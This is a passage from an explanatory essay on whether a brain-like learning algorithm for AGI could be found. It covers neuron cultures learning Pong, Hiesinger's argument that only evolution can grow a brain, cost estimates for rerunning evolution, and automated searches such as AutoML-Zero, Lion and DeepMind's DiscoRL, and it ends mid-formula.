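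When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of pulses at random times and places, and the ball then set off in a random direction. The team chose this feedback because of the free energy principle, a theory developed by Karl Friston, who co-wrote the study. It holds that living systems act to keep their sensory input predictable, so the cells should come to avoid misses. A well-known objection to the principle as a theory of what people want is that a dark room is very predictable, yet few people choose to stay in one.

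The team compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the last fifteen. Average rallies grew longer with both mouse and human cells, but not with a chip that held no cells, cells that received no information about the ball, or a paddle driven by random noise. The noise moved the paddle more than the cells did, so extra movement alone doesn't explain the improvement.

A follow-up varied the feedback after a miss. Some cultures received the usual pulses, and others received silence. For a third group, the ball kept bouncing and the cells still received its position. Only the cultures that received pulses improved over time, so information about the ball was not enough without a consequence for missing it.

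The improvement was statistically clear but modest in practice. The researchers counted any rally of more than three hits as long. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports about 69 rallies per session, or one every 17 seconds including the penalties. The original team also found no robust improvement from day to day, and the cultures seemed to start again each session.

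Khajehnejad's team, which also included Cortical Labs researchers, found that the cultures outperformed three standard reinforcement-learning programs when each program had only 70 games to practise. Such programs usually need far more practice, so the result is evidence that the cultures improved quickly, but it doesn't show that they would still outperform the programs over more games.

### Was it learning?

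Thirty neuroscientists objected in a letter to the journal that had published the study. The letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), described a widespread negative reaction among scientists. Part of the problem was the word "sentience", which Kagan's team defined as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Most readers would take it to mean having feelings, and the experiment provides no evidence of those. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre was willing to talk about learning but described what the cells did as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

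The cells learned in a minimal sense, since their behaviour changed with feedback and their performance in the game improved. That doesn't show they were trying to hit the ball. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the regular pulses might have stabilized synapses and the random ones disrupted them. If so, patterns of activity that happened to produce hits would have lasted longer. Even lifeless material may be able to improve at such a game. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* cites an experiment in which a hydrogel, a water-filled polymer, got better at Pong when researchers connected it in a similar way. A rising score alone therefore can't establish that neurons are doing anything brain-like.

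### Who assigned the credit?

Robbins's team used organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from mouse stem cells, and gave them the harder task of moving a virtual cart left and right to stop a pole on it from falling. Pulses to two neurons encoded the pole's angle, and the firing of two others pushed the cart. When the average of the last five attempts fell below the average of the last twenty, the tissue received a burst of training pulses. The team tried three versions of this in 15-minute cycles, and counted a cycle as proficient if it beat a threshold that the best random controller reached only 1 per cent of the time.

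| Training pulses | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Sent to randomly chosen neurons | 68 | 4.4% |
| Sent to pairs of neurons chosen by a reinforcement-learning program | 92 | 22.8% |

UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), reports a larger difference, 4.5 per cent against 46 per cent. The higher figure seems to come from separate trials that used only the adaptive method. The University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods*, a notice about the patent, gives more than 45 per cent for those trials and 23 per cent for trials that switched between methods. The fivefold difference in the table is therefore the fairer comparison.

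In the successful version, the tissue changed, but a conventional program did much of the credit assignment by tracking which pairs of neurons had produced improvements and choosing where to send the next pulses. After 45 minutes of rest, performance returned to its starting level. David Haussler, one of the team's leaders, thinks lasting improvement will probably need organoids that include several of the brain regions animals use to learn.

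The same question is harder to answer for a 2026 demonstration in which human neurons on a Cortical Labs chip played the shooting game Doom. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the programmer Sean Cole paired the cells with a standard learning algorithm, and that the combination did better than the algorithm alone. But *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Cole's warning that the software that decodes the spikes "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it may learn to play the game itself without using the neurons' signals. Cole included settings that let other people test for this.

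Anyone coupling a learning algorithm to a body faces the same problem, because the interface can hide a weak learner or hold back a good one, depending on its design. Kagan's cultures did better in the final pilot study, when the pulses carried more information about the ball, than in the earlier ones. The dish experiments suggest that real synapses with real plasticity aren't enough for much intelligence, but they can't show what was missing, because the cultures lacked a normal brain's architecture, its dopamine system and most of its cells.

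### Seeing through the skin

People can learn to use sensory inputs that none of their ancestors had. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a chair with a 20-by-20 grid of small vibrating points in its back. A camera controlled the points, so blind people sitting in the chair felt the camera's picture on their skin. With practice they learned to recognize objects and faces. A later system, The vOICe, turns a camera's picture into sound by scanning it from left to right, using pitch for height and loudness for brightness.

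Along with the rewired ferrets, this is good evidence that a brain-like learner wouldn't need its input in one exact format. Engineers could probably connect a camera without copying the optic nerve's code, as long as the signals kept enough of the picture's structure. It also seems to matter who controls the camera. Bach-y-Rita's users began to perceive objects as in front of them when they moved the camera themselves, but felt only patterns on their backs when somebody else moved it.

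These devices still give poor vision. Four hundred points carry far less information than the roughly one million fibres in each optic nerve, and The vOICe takes about a second to scan a picture. The users had also already learned about objects, and someone could explain the device to them. Their new signals travelled through skin or ears that evolution had already connected to the cortex. Sensory substitution also doesn't show that rewards are as flexible as the senses, since the users kept all their ordinary human motives.

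### Does it need a childhood?

The algorithm also needs an environment to learn from. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that, for a machine with the right learning algorithm and reward function, the minimum would be a simulated space where it could move around and stack blocks, plus free two-way access to the internet, especially YouTube. He thought this would probably be enough for superhuman ability, though not for safety. He expects training and debugging a finished algorithm to take only a couple of years.

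The blocks give the machine something to act on, which may matter more than having a lifelike body. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein let one kitten walk around while a second rode in a carriage that copied the first one's movements, so both saw much the same things. The second kitten later failed to put out its paws as it approached a surface, but recovered after a couple of days of moving freely. Kittens apparently need to connect what they do with what they see. A simulated body could provide that connection, though stacking blocks may be too narrow a task to teach everything children learn by handling things.

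One reader objected that even the correct algorithm would need other people to imitate. Children learn language and much else from adults, and the reader knew of no brilliant person who had grown up without human contact. Byrnes answered with Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created after schools brought them together, though nobody had taught them a grammatical language. This example shows that children can invent a language in far less time than the centuries the reader had suggested. But those children had one another and human social instincts, so they are poor evidence about a solitary machine with rewards chosen by an engineer.

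Byrnes argues that AGI wouldn't have to build human culture from little, as early humans did, because his proposed environment already includes a great deal of it. This answers the objection about isolated children if a machine can learn from recordings and strangers online what a child learns from a parent. A parent notices what a child has misunderstood and chooses what to show them next, which a library of videos can't do. People online could sometimes do this, if the machine's rewards led it to ask them.

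## Can only evolution find such an algorithm?

Even if a short learning algorithm exists, people may be unable to find it. Peter Robin Hiesinger, who studies how genes wire fruit fly brains, thinks nobody can design anything like a human brain. He argues that a brain has to grow from a genome, and that only evolution can produce that genome.

### Growth without a blueprint

The argument of Hiesinger, in *The Self-Assembling Brain*, can be set out in four steps:

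1. The genome contains no blueprint of the finished brain.
2. The wiring appears step by step as the animal grows, and each step creates the conditions for the next.
3. Nobody can work out the finished wiring from the genome without running the whole process.
4. Nobody can therefore tell in advance which changes to the genome would improve the brain. The only way forward is to make changes, grow the results and keep whatever works, as evolution does.

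Hiesinger calls this kind of development algorithmic growth. It depends on feedback between the genome and the proteins that cells make from it. Nearly every cell in an animal has the same genome but uses only part of it at any moment. Some of the proteins a cell makes attach to its DNA and change which genes it uses next. A step in development may be possible at only one moment in an animal's life, because the right proteins are present together only then.

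In the Brain Inspired podcast interview *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), Hiesinger gives an example of how hard a mutation's effects are to foresee. Suppose a mutation makes a common metabolic enzyme 5 per cent more active. The heart and kidneys work as before. But one type of neuron happens to be forming its connections just when the enzyme matters, and the faster metabolism changes how long it has to form them. It ends up with more connections of one kind and fewer of another. A biologist who knew everything about the enzyme would have had no reason to expect this. Evolution doesn't require such a prediction, because selection depends only on how well animals with the mutation do.

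Hiesinger also treats learning as a continuation of growth. Before birth, waves of activity sweep through parts of the brain and change its connections, although no signals have arrived from the outside world. Engineers usually design a network, switch it on and then train it, but a brain is already active while it is still growing.

### A pattern that has to be grown

Hiesinger illustrates the third step with Rule 110, a program simple enough to run by hand on squared paper. It starts with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and produces a new row beneath it. A new cell is 1 if the cell above it or that cell's right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell above and both its neighbours are all 1.

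Starting from a single 1, with zeros on both sides, the first eight rows are:

| Row | Cells |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 111 |
| 4 | 1101 |
| 5 | 11111 |
| 6 | 110001 |
| 7 | 1110011 |
| 8 | 11010111 |

The fourth row is 1101, though most people would guess 1111 from the first three. The middle cell of row 3 has a 1 on each side, so the exception applies and the cell below it is 0. Later rows become much more intricate. In the 1990s Matthew Cook, who worked for the physicist Stephen Wolfram, proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row.

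Hiesinger takes this to mean that no formula could produce row 1,000 without working through the rows before it. He says, "There's only one way to do it. You need to let it grow." He sees no reason to expect a shortcut for a genome if a rule this simple has none. He admits that Rule 110 is not a good model of brain development, and uses it only to show how much can come from a tiny set of instructions.

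Cook's proof is narrower than Hiesinger suggests. It shows that no general method can determine, for every possible starting row, whether a chosen pattern will ever appear. Particular starting rows may still have shortcuts, and row 1,000 is easy to compute by running the rule. The proof therefore supports caution about predicting what genomes do, but it can't show that every genome is unpredictable.

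Researchers also disagree about whether growth creates information. Writing out row 1,000 takes 1,000 bits, one for each cell. Generating it takes 8 bits for the rule, about 10 for the row number, and a short program to apply the rule. Hiesinger says that time and energy supply the rest of the information. *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity”* draws on work by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who showed that nothing can be more complex than the program and data that produce it. By that measure, row 1,000 contains no more information than its short description, and the brain's wiring must be far simpler than a list of its connections makes it look.

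Chaitin's measure is the Kolmogorov complexity described earlier, which doesn't count the computation needed to run the program. But Hiesinger's argument requires only that the finished brain be hard to predict, not that growth create information.

### People design programs they can't predict

The last step of the argument is flawed. Even if nobody can predict what a program will do without running it, which means there is no shortcut to running it, someone may still be able to design it.

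Cook's own proof is a counterexample. To show that Rule 110 could carry out any computation, he had to work out which starting rows would make it do so. He found small moving patterns that behaved reliably and combined them, much as an engineer combines parts. Ordinary programming languages can also carry out any computation, so no general method can predict what every program will do, but programmers still write programs that work by building them from parts they understand.

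Backpropagation is an even closer comparison. Its inventors could not have predicted the final weights of a large network from their few lines of code, but they could still design the algorithm because they knew why each step would tend to reduce the error. Someone looking for the brain's learning algorithm needs the same kind of knowledge, a reason to expect that the algorithm will learn something useful.

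Hiesinger could reply that a genome isn't built from parts that anyone can understand separately. His enzyme example supports this and gives a strong reason to doubt that biologists could rewrite a human genome to order. But a programmer doesn't have to write in the genome's style. Development may also follow simpler principles than the enzyme example suggests. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that dividing cells leave a record of their family tree across the brain as gradual differences in gene activity, which growing nerve fibres could follow. An engineer could understand and use that principle without predicting the path of any individual fibre.

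Work in Hiesinger's own field is further evidence that not every detail matters. Researchers can kill half the cells in part of a fly's developing visual system, and the finished structure still looks normal. Each remaining cell follows its own program, and cells that would have lost out to competitors survive and fill the space. Someone designing a process this tolerant might get many details wrong and still have it work.

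Selection on outcomes can work where prediction fails. Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* describes a search over rules similar to Rule 110. The search made random changes to a rule and kept those that made the resulting pattern last at least as long before dying out. Nearly every run made progress, and some produced elaborate patterns that lasted hundreds of steps. The experiment shows that blind search can find surprising designs, but it didn't compare the search with human designers.

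Like evolution, engineers select on outcomes. They run a program, see it fail and change it. But they also examine the program to find out why it failed, so their next change is not random. Few engineers would disagree with Hiesinger if he meant only that somebody has to test the results.

### Human intelligence or general intelligence?

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear that Hiesinger wants to build specifically human intelligence. He says this needs every molecule that shapes a human brain, and that a simplified version might be amazing but would not be human. He accepts that people could build something more intelligent than a human in many other ways.

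TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* reports that Peter Robin Hiesinger considers "human-level intelligence" a confused idea. He thinks butterflies and people each have an intelligence suited to their own lives and don't belong on a single scale. He sees growing a machine's mind as biology does as the only known way to make it really human.

Read this way, the conclusion is more plausible but less relevant to AGI. A machine could learn a new trade or solve a scientific problem without having a human mind. Brain-like AGI needs the brain's main learning and decision principles, which is a stricter requirement than general competence but much looser than reproducing every molecule. People differ in thousands of molecular details and can still think. A mutation that makes one neuron connect to different neurons may change who someone is without changing how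 their brain learns.

Hiesinger also admits that artificial growth has achieved little. In the simplest kind of evolved network, each gene sets the weight of one connection, and the search changes genes at random and keeps the networks that perform best. To add growth, programmers let a few dozen genes switch one another on and off over hundreds of steps to produce the weights, and they have to repeat this for every candidate network. He told Brain Inspired that the computation needed quickly becomes unmanageable and that the results had never been better than those of deep learning, the usual method of training many-layered networks.

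He told TechTalks that such an effort needs to be justified by something evolved networks can do and deep learning cannot, and that nobody had demonstrated this yet. He hopes faster computers will change this, as they did for deep learning. They might, but supporters of any method that hasn't worked yet can blame slow computers, so the comparison gives no particular reason to expect success.

### Trial and error as a fallback

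The roboticist Hans Moravec was much more hopeful about evolution, but he didn't think it was the only way. On the website Edge, he observed that nobody had produced human-scale intelligence by conscious design or by simulating neurons, whereas evolution had produced it by gradual improvement. He expected the robot industry to repeat the process. Engineers would use whatever insight they had, and "when insight fails, Darwinian trial and error will suffice". Each new generation of robots would be based on the ones that had sold well.

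Moravec thought this would be fast. The largest nervous systems had doubled in mass about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion half a billion years ago, while the power of personal computers was doubling every year. He estimated that technology was advancing about 10 million times as fast as evolution and expected computers with humanlike power within thirty years.

Those figures compare the growth of hardware, not the number of designs tested. Zador writes that evolution selected the brain's wiring rules over hundreds of millions of years and "countless quadrillions of individuals". A robot industry might try a few thousand designs a year, so engineers would have to work out most of the design through insight and find the rest by trial and error. Engineering does work roughly this way, but that doesn't support the claim that only evolution can succeed.

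Clune wants to automate much more of the work. He describes the usual approach to AI as finding dozens of building blocks, such as forms of memory, attention and planning, and then somehow combining them. The successful attempts he cites combined roughly six to thirteen. His alternative, which has three "pillars", is an AI-generating algorithm, a program that automatically discovers the blocks and how to combine them.

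The first is a search for architectures, or network layouts. The second is a search for learning algorithms, usually called meta-learning. In one version, the outer loop looks for starting weights from which a network can quickly learn any of a range of tasks using an ordinary learning rule. In another, it trains a network that can still get better at a new task after its weights are fixed, because its changing activity stores information about what has worked so far.

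The third pillar, which Clune considers the hardest, is generating the environments that the learners need. A program can become superb at Go by playing against itself, but it will never learn to write poetry that way because Go involves no poetry. An AI-generating algorithm would have to invent new environments, decide what counts as success in each, and present them in an order that suits the learner.

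Deciding what to reward is difficult. Clune borrows the example of trying to breed intelligence by giving bacteria IQ tests. All the bacteria would fail, so the breeder couldn't tell which to keep. A reward can also steer the search in the wrong direction. Paying engineers to heat food faster would probably not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. Keeping whatever works therefore helps only if there are intermediate designs that already work at something. Natural evolution had such designs, because every ancestor of humans could survive and reproduce.

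Clune thinks his approach is more likely than building AI by hand to reach general AI first, though he is highly uncertain. His main evidence is the history of computer vision. Researchers spent decades designing features such as edge detectors by hand, but from about 2012, networks that learned their own features did better. He expects the same to happen to learning algorithms. But he also points out that the outer loop can use methods other than evolution, including gradient descent, so Hiesinger's conclusion doesn't follow even if Clune is right about automation.

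### Engineers in evolution's place

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes compares the genome to the source code for training a machine, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult's way of thinking to the trained network. Evolution produced the genome, but engineers write the source code, so nothing in the machine's development has to correspond to evolution.

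He supports this with the history of technology. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds and studied how wings work, rather than breeding aircraft. Similarly, he wrote in 2021 that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and that "None of them were discovered by an automated search over a space of algorithms."

Byrnes thinks this record reflects the nature of learning algorithms, which he considers simple enough for people to understand but too computationally demanding to run millions of times. The limit on runs matters because each test provides very little information. Suppose a candidate algorithm needs a month to show how well it learns. Testing 1,000 candidates at once and keeping the best supplies at most about 10 bits of information, because log<sub>2</sub>(1,000) is about 10. Ten years of monthly rounds would supply at most about 1,200 bits, or about 150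 characters of code.

That could be enough to tune a design that people already have (Byrnes guesses that specifying how the areas of the cortex differ would take hundreds or low thousands of bits), but it is far too little to invent a complicated learning algorithm from nothing. A search can do better if its tasks take seconds instead of months, or if it can calculate gradients through the learning process. But rules that work on short tasks may fail on longer ones, as with ImageNet, where many rules that did well on small pictures failed on large ones.

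One commenter on the essay objected that Byrnes had ignored most of the relevant research, including Clune's programme and AutoML-Zero, a project that searches for learning algorithms. They asked why a 2021 paper by Co-Reyes and colleagues wasn't an example of evolutionary search inventing temporal-difference learning, the method that gives credit to an action before its reward arrives. Byrnes replied that the search had chosen among fewer than 2<sup>104</sup> formulas, and that the researchers had deliberately included temporal-difference learning among them. The winning formula also had to be placed inside code written by people, which he guessed ran to thousands of lines.

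His reply is convincing about that experiment. The search selected an important part of the algorithm, but people had supplied the rest and knew what a good answer might look like. His reply doesn't show that a broader search would fail. Byrnes wrote that AGI might be only a few more such searches away, though he doubted it.

The same commenter appealed to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Byrnes answered that Sutton's successful examples are all learning algorithms that people wrote. He takes the lesson to be that people should stop programming in facts about chess or trucks, but can keep inventing better ways to learn such facts. Clune extends the lesson to the learning algorithms themselves. History supports Byrnes's version more directly, but a long record of human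 invention doesn't prove that automation will never overtake it.

Other commenters questioned whether the record is as one-sided as Byrnes claims. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could read an article and answer questions about it. Nobody programmed that ability. It emerged when the network was trained by gradient descent. Byrnes excluded this kind of learning because it doesn't change the model's weights, and he didn't think it could build up new knowledge indefinitely. One commenter replied that he seemed to be defining a learning algorithm as one that humans understand, which would make his claim true by definition. The objection is reasonable, since an automated process did produce a system that learns in some sense. But people designed that process, which was gradient descent rather than evolution.

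Byrnes also expects an algorithm found by automated search to run slowly. For example, if the search can only adjust a network that multiplies large tables of numbers, it might find a way to sort a list by multiplication, but ordinary sorting code would be much faster. Byrnes and a commenter disagree about the size of the slowdown, which neither measured. Byrnes thinks it could be many orders of magnitude. The commenter put it at well under a factor of ten for anything people care about, provided that engineers chose a flexible network suited to their chips.

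### What would it cost to run evolution again?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a draft report that used biology to estimate how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI. She counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, sets out her figure for a human lifetime:

10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds (about 30 years) = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

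That much computation cost about $10 million in 2019. Cotra then multiplied by about 1,000, because she expected human technology to be less efficient than the brain. She gave the lifetime estimate only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast. One of her reasons was that companies could already have afforded this much computation and hadn't produced such an AI. Byrnes answers that companies can't run the algorithm until someone finds it.

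Cotra's estimate for evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, covers the computation done by the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries. A constant population of 10<sup>21</sup> tiny animals, each with a nervous system doing 10<sup>4</sup> operations a second, would reach this total in 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years.

The table converts these figures into money at the 2019 price. It also includes two rough guesses of what it would cost to get an automated process to produce a capable learning algorithm. Both come from a commenter on Byrnes's earlier essay, who had moved from the lower guess to the higher one because progress in meta-learning had been weak.

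| | FLOP | Cost at the 2019 price |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10<sup>24</sup> | $10 million |
| One lifetime, with Cotra's allowance for inefficiency | 10<sup>27</sup> | $10 billion |
| Automated search, lower guess | 10<sup>28</sup> | $100 billion |
| Automated search, higher guess | 10<sup>33</sup> | $10 quadrillion |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | $1 trillion trillion |

The world economy produces around $100 trillion a year, so paying for the computing in the last row would take about ten billion years of its entire output. The price of computing would have to halve about 43 times to bring the cost down to $100 billion.

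The lifetime figure measures the computation needed to run the brain's algorithm once, after somebody has found it, while the evolution figure includes the computation needed to find it. People designing the algorithm by hand would need many attempts, but Byrnes thinks one or two full-length runs might be enough if they did most of their testing on a smaller scale. Evolution used the equivalent of 10<sup>17</sup> human lifetimes of computation, so even if engineers needed a thousand full-length runs, they would use only a hundred-trillionth as much.

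A deliberate search could also need much less computation than natural evolution, which mostly selected for traits that have little to do with intelligence, such as resistance to disease. Programmers could select directly for learning and start from algorithms that already work. But Cotra's figure covers only nervous systems, leaving out the animals' bodies, their surroundings and the growth of each brain from an egg, which Hiesinger considers essential.

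All these estimates assume that a second run of evolution would succeed. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained in 2012 why our own existence is weak evidence for that. Anyone who wonders how often intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did, whether that happens on one in a million planets with animal life or on nearly all of them. We therefore can't infer from evolution's success here which is true. If the odds are one in a million, repeating evolution would take a million attempts on average, which raises the expected computation from 10<sup>41</sup> to 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP.

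Other animals provide some evidence that avoids this problem. Crows and octopuses evolved impressive problem-solving separately from our ancestors, and we would exist whether or not they had. That suggests such abilities are not a fluke once animals have nervous systems. This evidence doesn't show how likely nervous systems were to evolve, and only one surviving species has developed science.

So although evolution's success makes Clune certain that automated search can work, it doesn't show that anyone has the resources to do it. If intelligence did depend on a rare accident, a blind search might need the same accident to happen again. Engineers wouldn't, because they can study the brains that the first accident produced.

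## What have automated searches for learning algorithms found?

Rerunning evolution is infeasible, but researchers have run many smaller searches for better ways to learn. Some vary a network's weights or wiring, and others vary the learning rule, the source code of a whole training program, or a program that grows the wiring. The searches also differ in how they choose the next candidate, and only some do it the way evolution does.

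### Four ways to improve a rule

Suppose a learner has one weight, which starts at 0 and works best at 2. Its learning rule raises the weight once, by *r*, which is currently 0.5. After learning, the weight is 1.5 too low. If the loss is half the square of that shortfall, it is 1.125.

A blind search changes *r* at random and keeps whatever works better. It might train one learner with *r* = 0.4 and another with *r* = 0.6, get losses of 1.28 and 0.98, and keep 0.6. An evolution strategy also uses the size of the difference. The loss fell by 0.3 when *r* rose by 0.2, so raising *r* reduces the loss by about 1.5 per unit of *r*, and the search raises *r* in proportion to that rate. A gradient search gets the same 1.5 by using calculus to work backwards from the loss through the update, without training learners with other values of *r*. Given the rule as code, a language model can generate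 a different kind of rule, such as one whose step depends on the remaining error.

All four methods can improve a single number in a learning rule. If the rule has a million numbers, each mutant's score reflects the combined effect of a million changes, while a gradient shows how a small change to each number would affect the score. But a blind search needs only a score, whereas a computer can calculate the gradient only if it can work backwards through every step of learning.

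In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to fine-tune language models with billions of weights. They tested only about 30 mutated copies in each generation and did better than standard reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. But backpropagation had already trained those models on text, and the search changed only their weights, so it did not find a new learning algorithm.

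### Backpropagation from an empty program

The clearest case of an evolutionary search finding a learning algorithm is AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues at Google described in 2020. Their search started with empty programs, each with one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the right answers. The search filled these parts with instructions from a list of about 65 basic mathematical operations. It repeatedly took the best of a few randomly chosen programs, copied it, changed the copy at random and deleted the oldest program.

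No operation on the list calculated a gradient for a whole network, but the search still assembled a two-layer network that learned by backpropagation. It then added refinements that people had also invented, such as averaging the weights over time. Its best program distinguished two kinds of CIFAR-10 photograph with about 84 per cent accuracy, compared with about 82 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network.

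So blind mutation can produce backpropagation, at least when each test takes very little compute. The team shrank the photographs to at most a few hundred numbers each, which let one processor core test thousands of programs a second. Even then, they estimated that a working program for a trivial task could be as rare as one in a trillion. The search also relied on operations and tasks that people had chosen, and the algorithm it found had been known for decades.

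Three years later, a similar search found something new. Xiangning Chen, Chen Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, looked for better optimizers. An optimizer is the part of a training program that turns gradients into weight changes. They started from AdamW, a standard optimizer, and let random mutations rewrite it. One run used 100 of Google's TPU chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Most duplicated earlier ones, so the search had to test only about 20,000 to 30,000 of them on small training tasks. The researchers then simplified the winner by hand and named it Lion. Apart from a term that gradually shrinks the weights, its rule is:

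change in weight = −*η* × sign(0.9 × *m* + 0.1 × *g*)

Here *g* is the latest gradient, *m* is a running average of earlier ones, and *η* is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction, so a weight whose averaged gradient is 5 moves as far as one whose averaged gradient is 0.001.

Lion, which was found by an evolutionary search, raised the accuracy of some image classifiers on ImageNet by up to 2 percentage points, and Google used it in its search-advertising models. But Lion is only part of a learning algorithm, because it still needs backpropagation to supply gradients.

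### A learning rule that nobody wrote

Other researchers have used gradients to search for the learning rule itself. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reported a rule found entirely on toy problems that also worked, to some extent, on Atari video games. The strongest result came in 2025 from Google DeepMind, where Oh, Kemaev and colleagues ran a much larger search of the same general kind. They describe it in *disco rl*, a summary of their Nature paper *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*.

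A reinforcement-learning rule usually specifies what an agent should predict, such as future reward, and how its predictions should change after each experience. Oh's team left much of this unspecified. Besides choosing actions, each agent produced two lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, served as the learning rule. It took in short stretches of the agent's play and set targets for the agent's actions and for those numbers. The agent then adjusted its weights to move towards the targets. The meta-network started with random weights, so at first the agents learned nothing useful from it.

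To improve the meta-network, the outer loop calculated how a small change to it would alter the agents' updates and, through those updates, their scores. The same calculation gave 1.5 in the example above, but here it covered many more weights. The search was not evolutionary, because it used no mutation or selection.

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a blogger's account of the paper, reports how much computing the searches used. The search for Disco57, the first rule, trained 128 agents on 57 Atari games, using 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours. The search for Disco103, the second, added two more families of games and used 206 agents and 2,048 cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. The best Atari rule appeared after roughly 600 million steps of play per game, about as many as in three ordinary training runs.

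People still fixed much of the system in advance. They designed the agents' networks, had the agents make two extra conventional predictions, chose how to measure the distance between an agent's outputs and its targets, and wrote the outer loop. The rewards came from the games. Inside each agent, backpropagation determined which weights to change.

Disco57 averaged 13.86 on Atari, on the usual scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score. The average leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. The blogger reports that this beat every published hand-designed rule, including DeepMind's own MuZero. Disco57 had an advantage because the search had used the same 57 games, though people have also spent years tuning hand-designed rules on Atari.

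The results on unfamiliar games are more convincing. Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and would have placed third in a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack. Disco103 reached human level on the survival game Crafter and came close to MuZero on the puzzle game Sokoban, although the search that produced it had used neither game. Some of the numbers without assigned meanings had become useful predictions; for example, they often spiked shortly before a large reward.

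### How well does the rule travel?

Disco103 performs worse in some other settings. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared it with DQN, a rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2015. He trained small networks on six tasks for 4 million steps each. The table gives five agents' average scores, where higher is better.

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---:|---:|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −97 | −82 |
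| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

The older, hand-designed rule did better on four of the six, and the difference on Seaquest is small compared with the variation between agents. The test put Disco103 at a disadvantage, because the Atari agents read the console's memory instead of the screen and had far less practice than DeepMind's agents. Still, a general learning rule should work with small networks and short training.

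Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 in teams, where each agent's partner is also learning, and compared it with MAPPO, a hand-designed rule for teams. In a cooking game, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with their usual partners but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and got in the way less often. In a short navigation task, a Disco103 team improved a great deal, but the improvement came from one agent's partner. When paired with the partner's original version, the trained agent did slightly worse than an untrained one. Disco103 overtook MAPPO on that task after eight times as much training.

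Gaspard's main experiment tested a way to generate training environments, which Clune considers the hardest part of automating AI design. He made games out of random neural networks and kept sixteen in which an ordinary learner could beat simple repeated actions. He then used them to train a new rule by DeepMind's method, which took about 616 hours of GPU time. The trained rule beat its untrained version on all 26 other games he tried, so training on random games can improve a rule's performance more generally. On the six of those games that are in the table, it scored below DQN every time.

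In 2021, Byrnes wrote that no well-known learning algorithm had come from an automated search. DeepMind's DiscoRL is a good reason to stop relying on that record. An automated search chose what the agents should predict and how they should learn from those predictions, and the resulting rule competes with the best ones people have written. The search also did much more than adjust a few settings that engineers understand, since nobody can yet fully explain what the meta-network does.

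Yet DiscoRL's search used gradients and worked inside a design that people had built around backpropagation, so it doesn't support the claim that only evolution can find such an algorithm. It shows that an automated search can find much of a reinforcement-learning rule once people have solved credit assignment inside the network. It leaves open whether a search could also find the brain's own solution to that problem.

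### Evolving how synapses change

Some researchers have used evolution to look for learning rules closer to the brain's. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (Miconi, 2021) used a network of 70 neurons, all connected to one another. Miconi chose the learning rule himself, a version of the reward-modulated rule described earlier, which jolts neurons at random and keeps changes that help. An evolution strategy then set each connection's starting weight and how readily it could change.

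In each trial, the network received two signals in turn, each 0 or 1, and had to give the answer the task required. It had 400 trials to learn a task from feedback. Evolution used 14 tasks. The evolved network was then tested on a new one, which was to report whether the two signals matched. It learned this task, while a random network learned almost nothing about it. When Miconi switched off plasticity and ran evolution again, the networks failed on the old tasks as well as the new one.

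This is a rare example of evolved synapses learning a task they had not evolved on. However, the new task belonged to the same small family as the old ones, the 16 possible ways to assign an answer to each pair of binary signals. Evolution took 1,000 generations of 1,000 networks, with at least 400 million trials in total. The trials were so simple that one graphics chip finished them in about 10 hours.

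Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, evolved more of the rule. They started with a general formula:

change in weight = *m* × (*A* × *x* × *y* + *B* × *x* + *C* × *y* + *D*)

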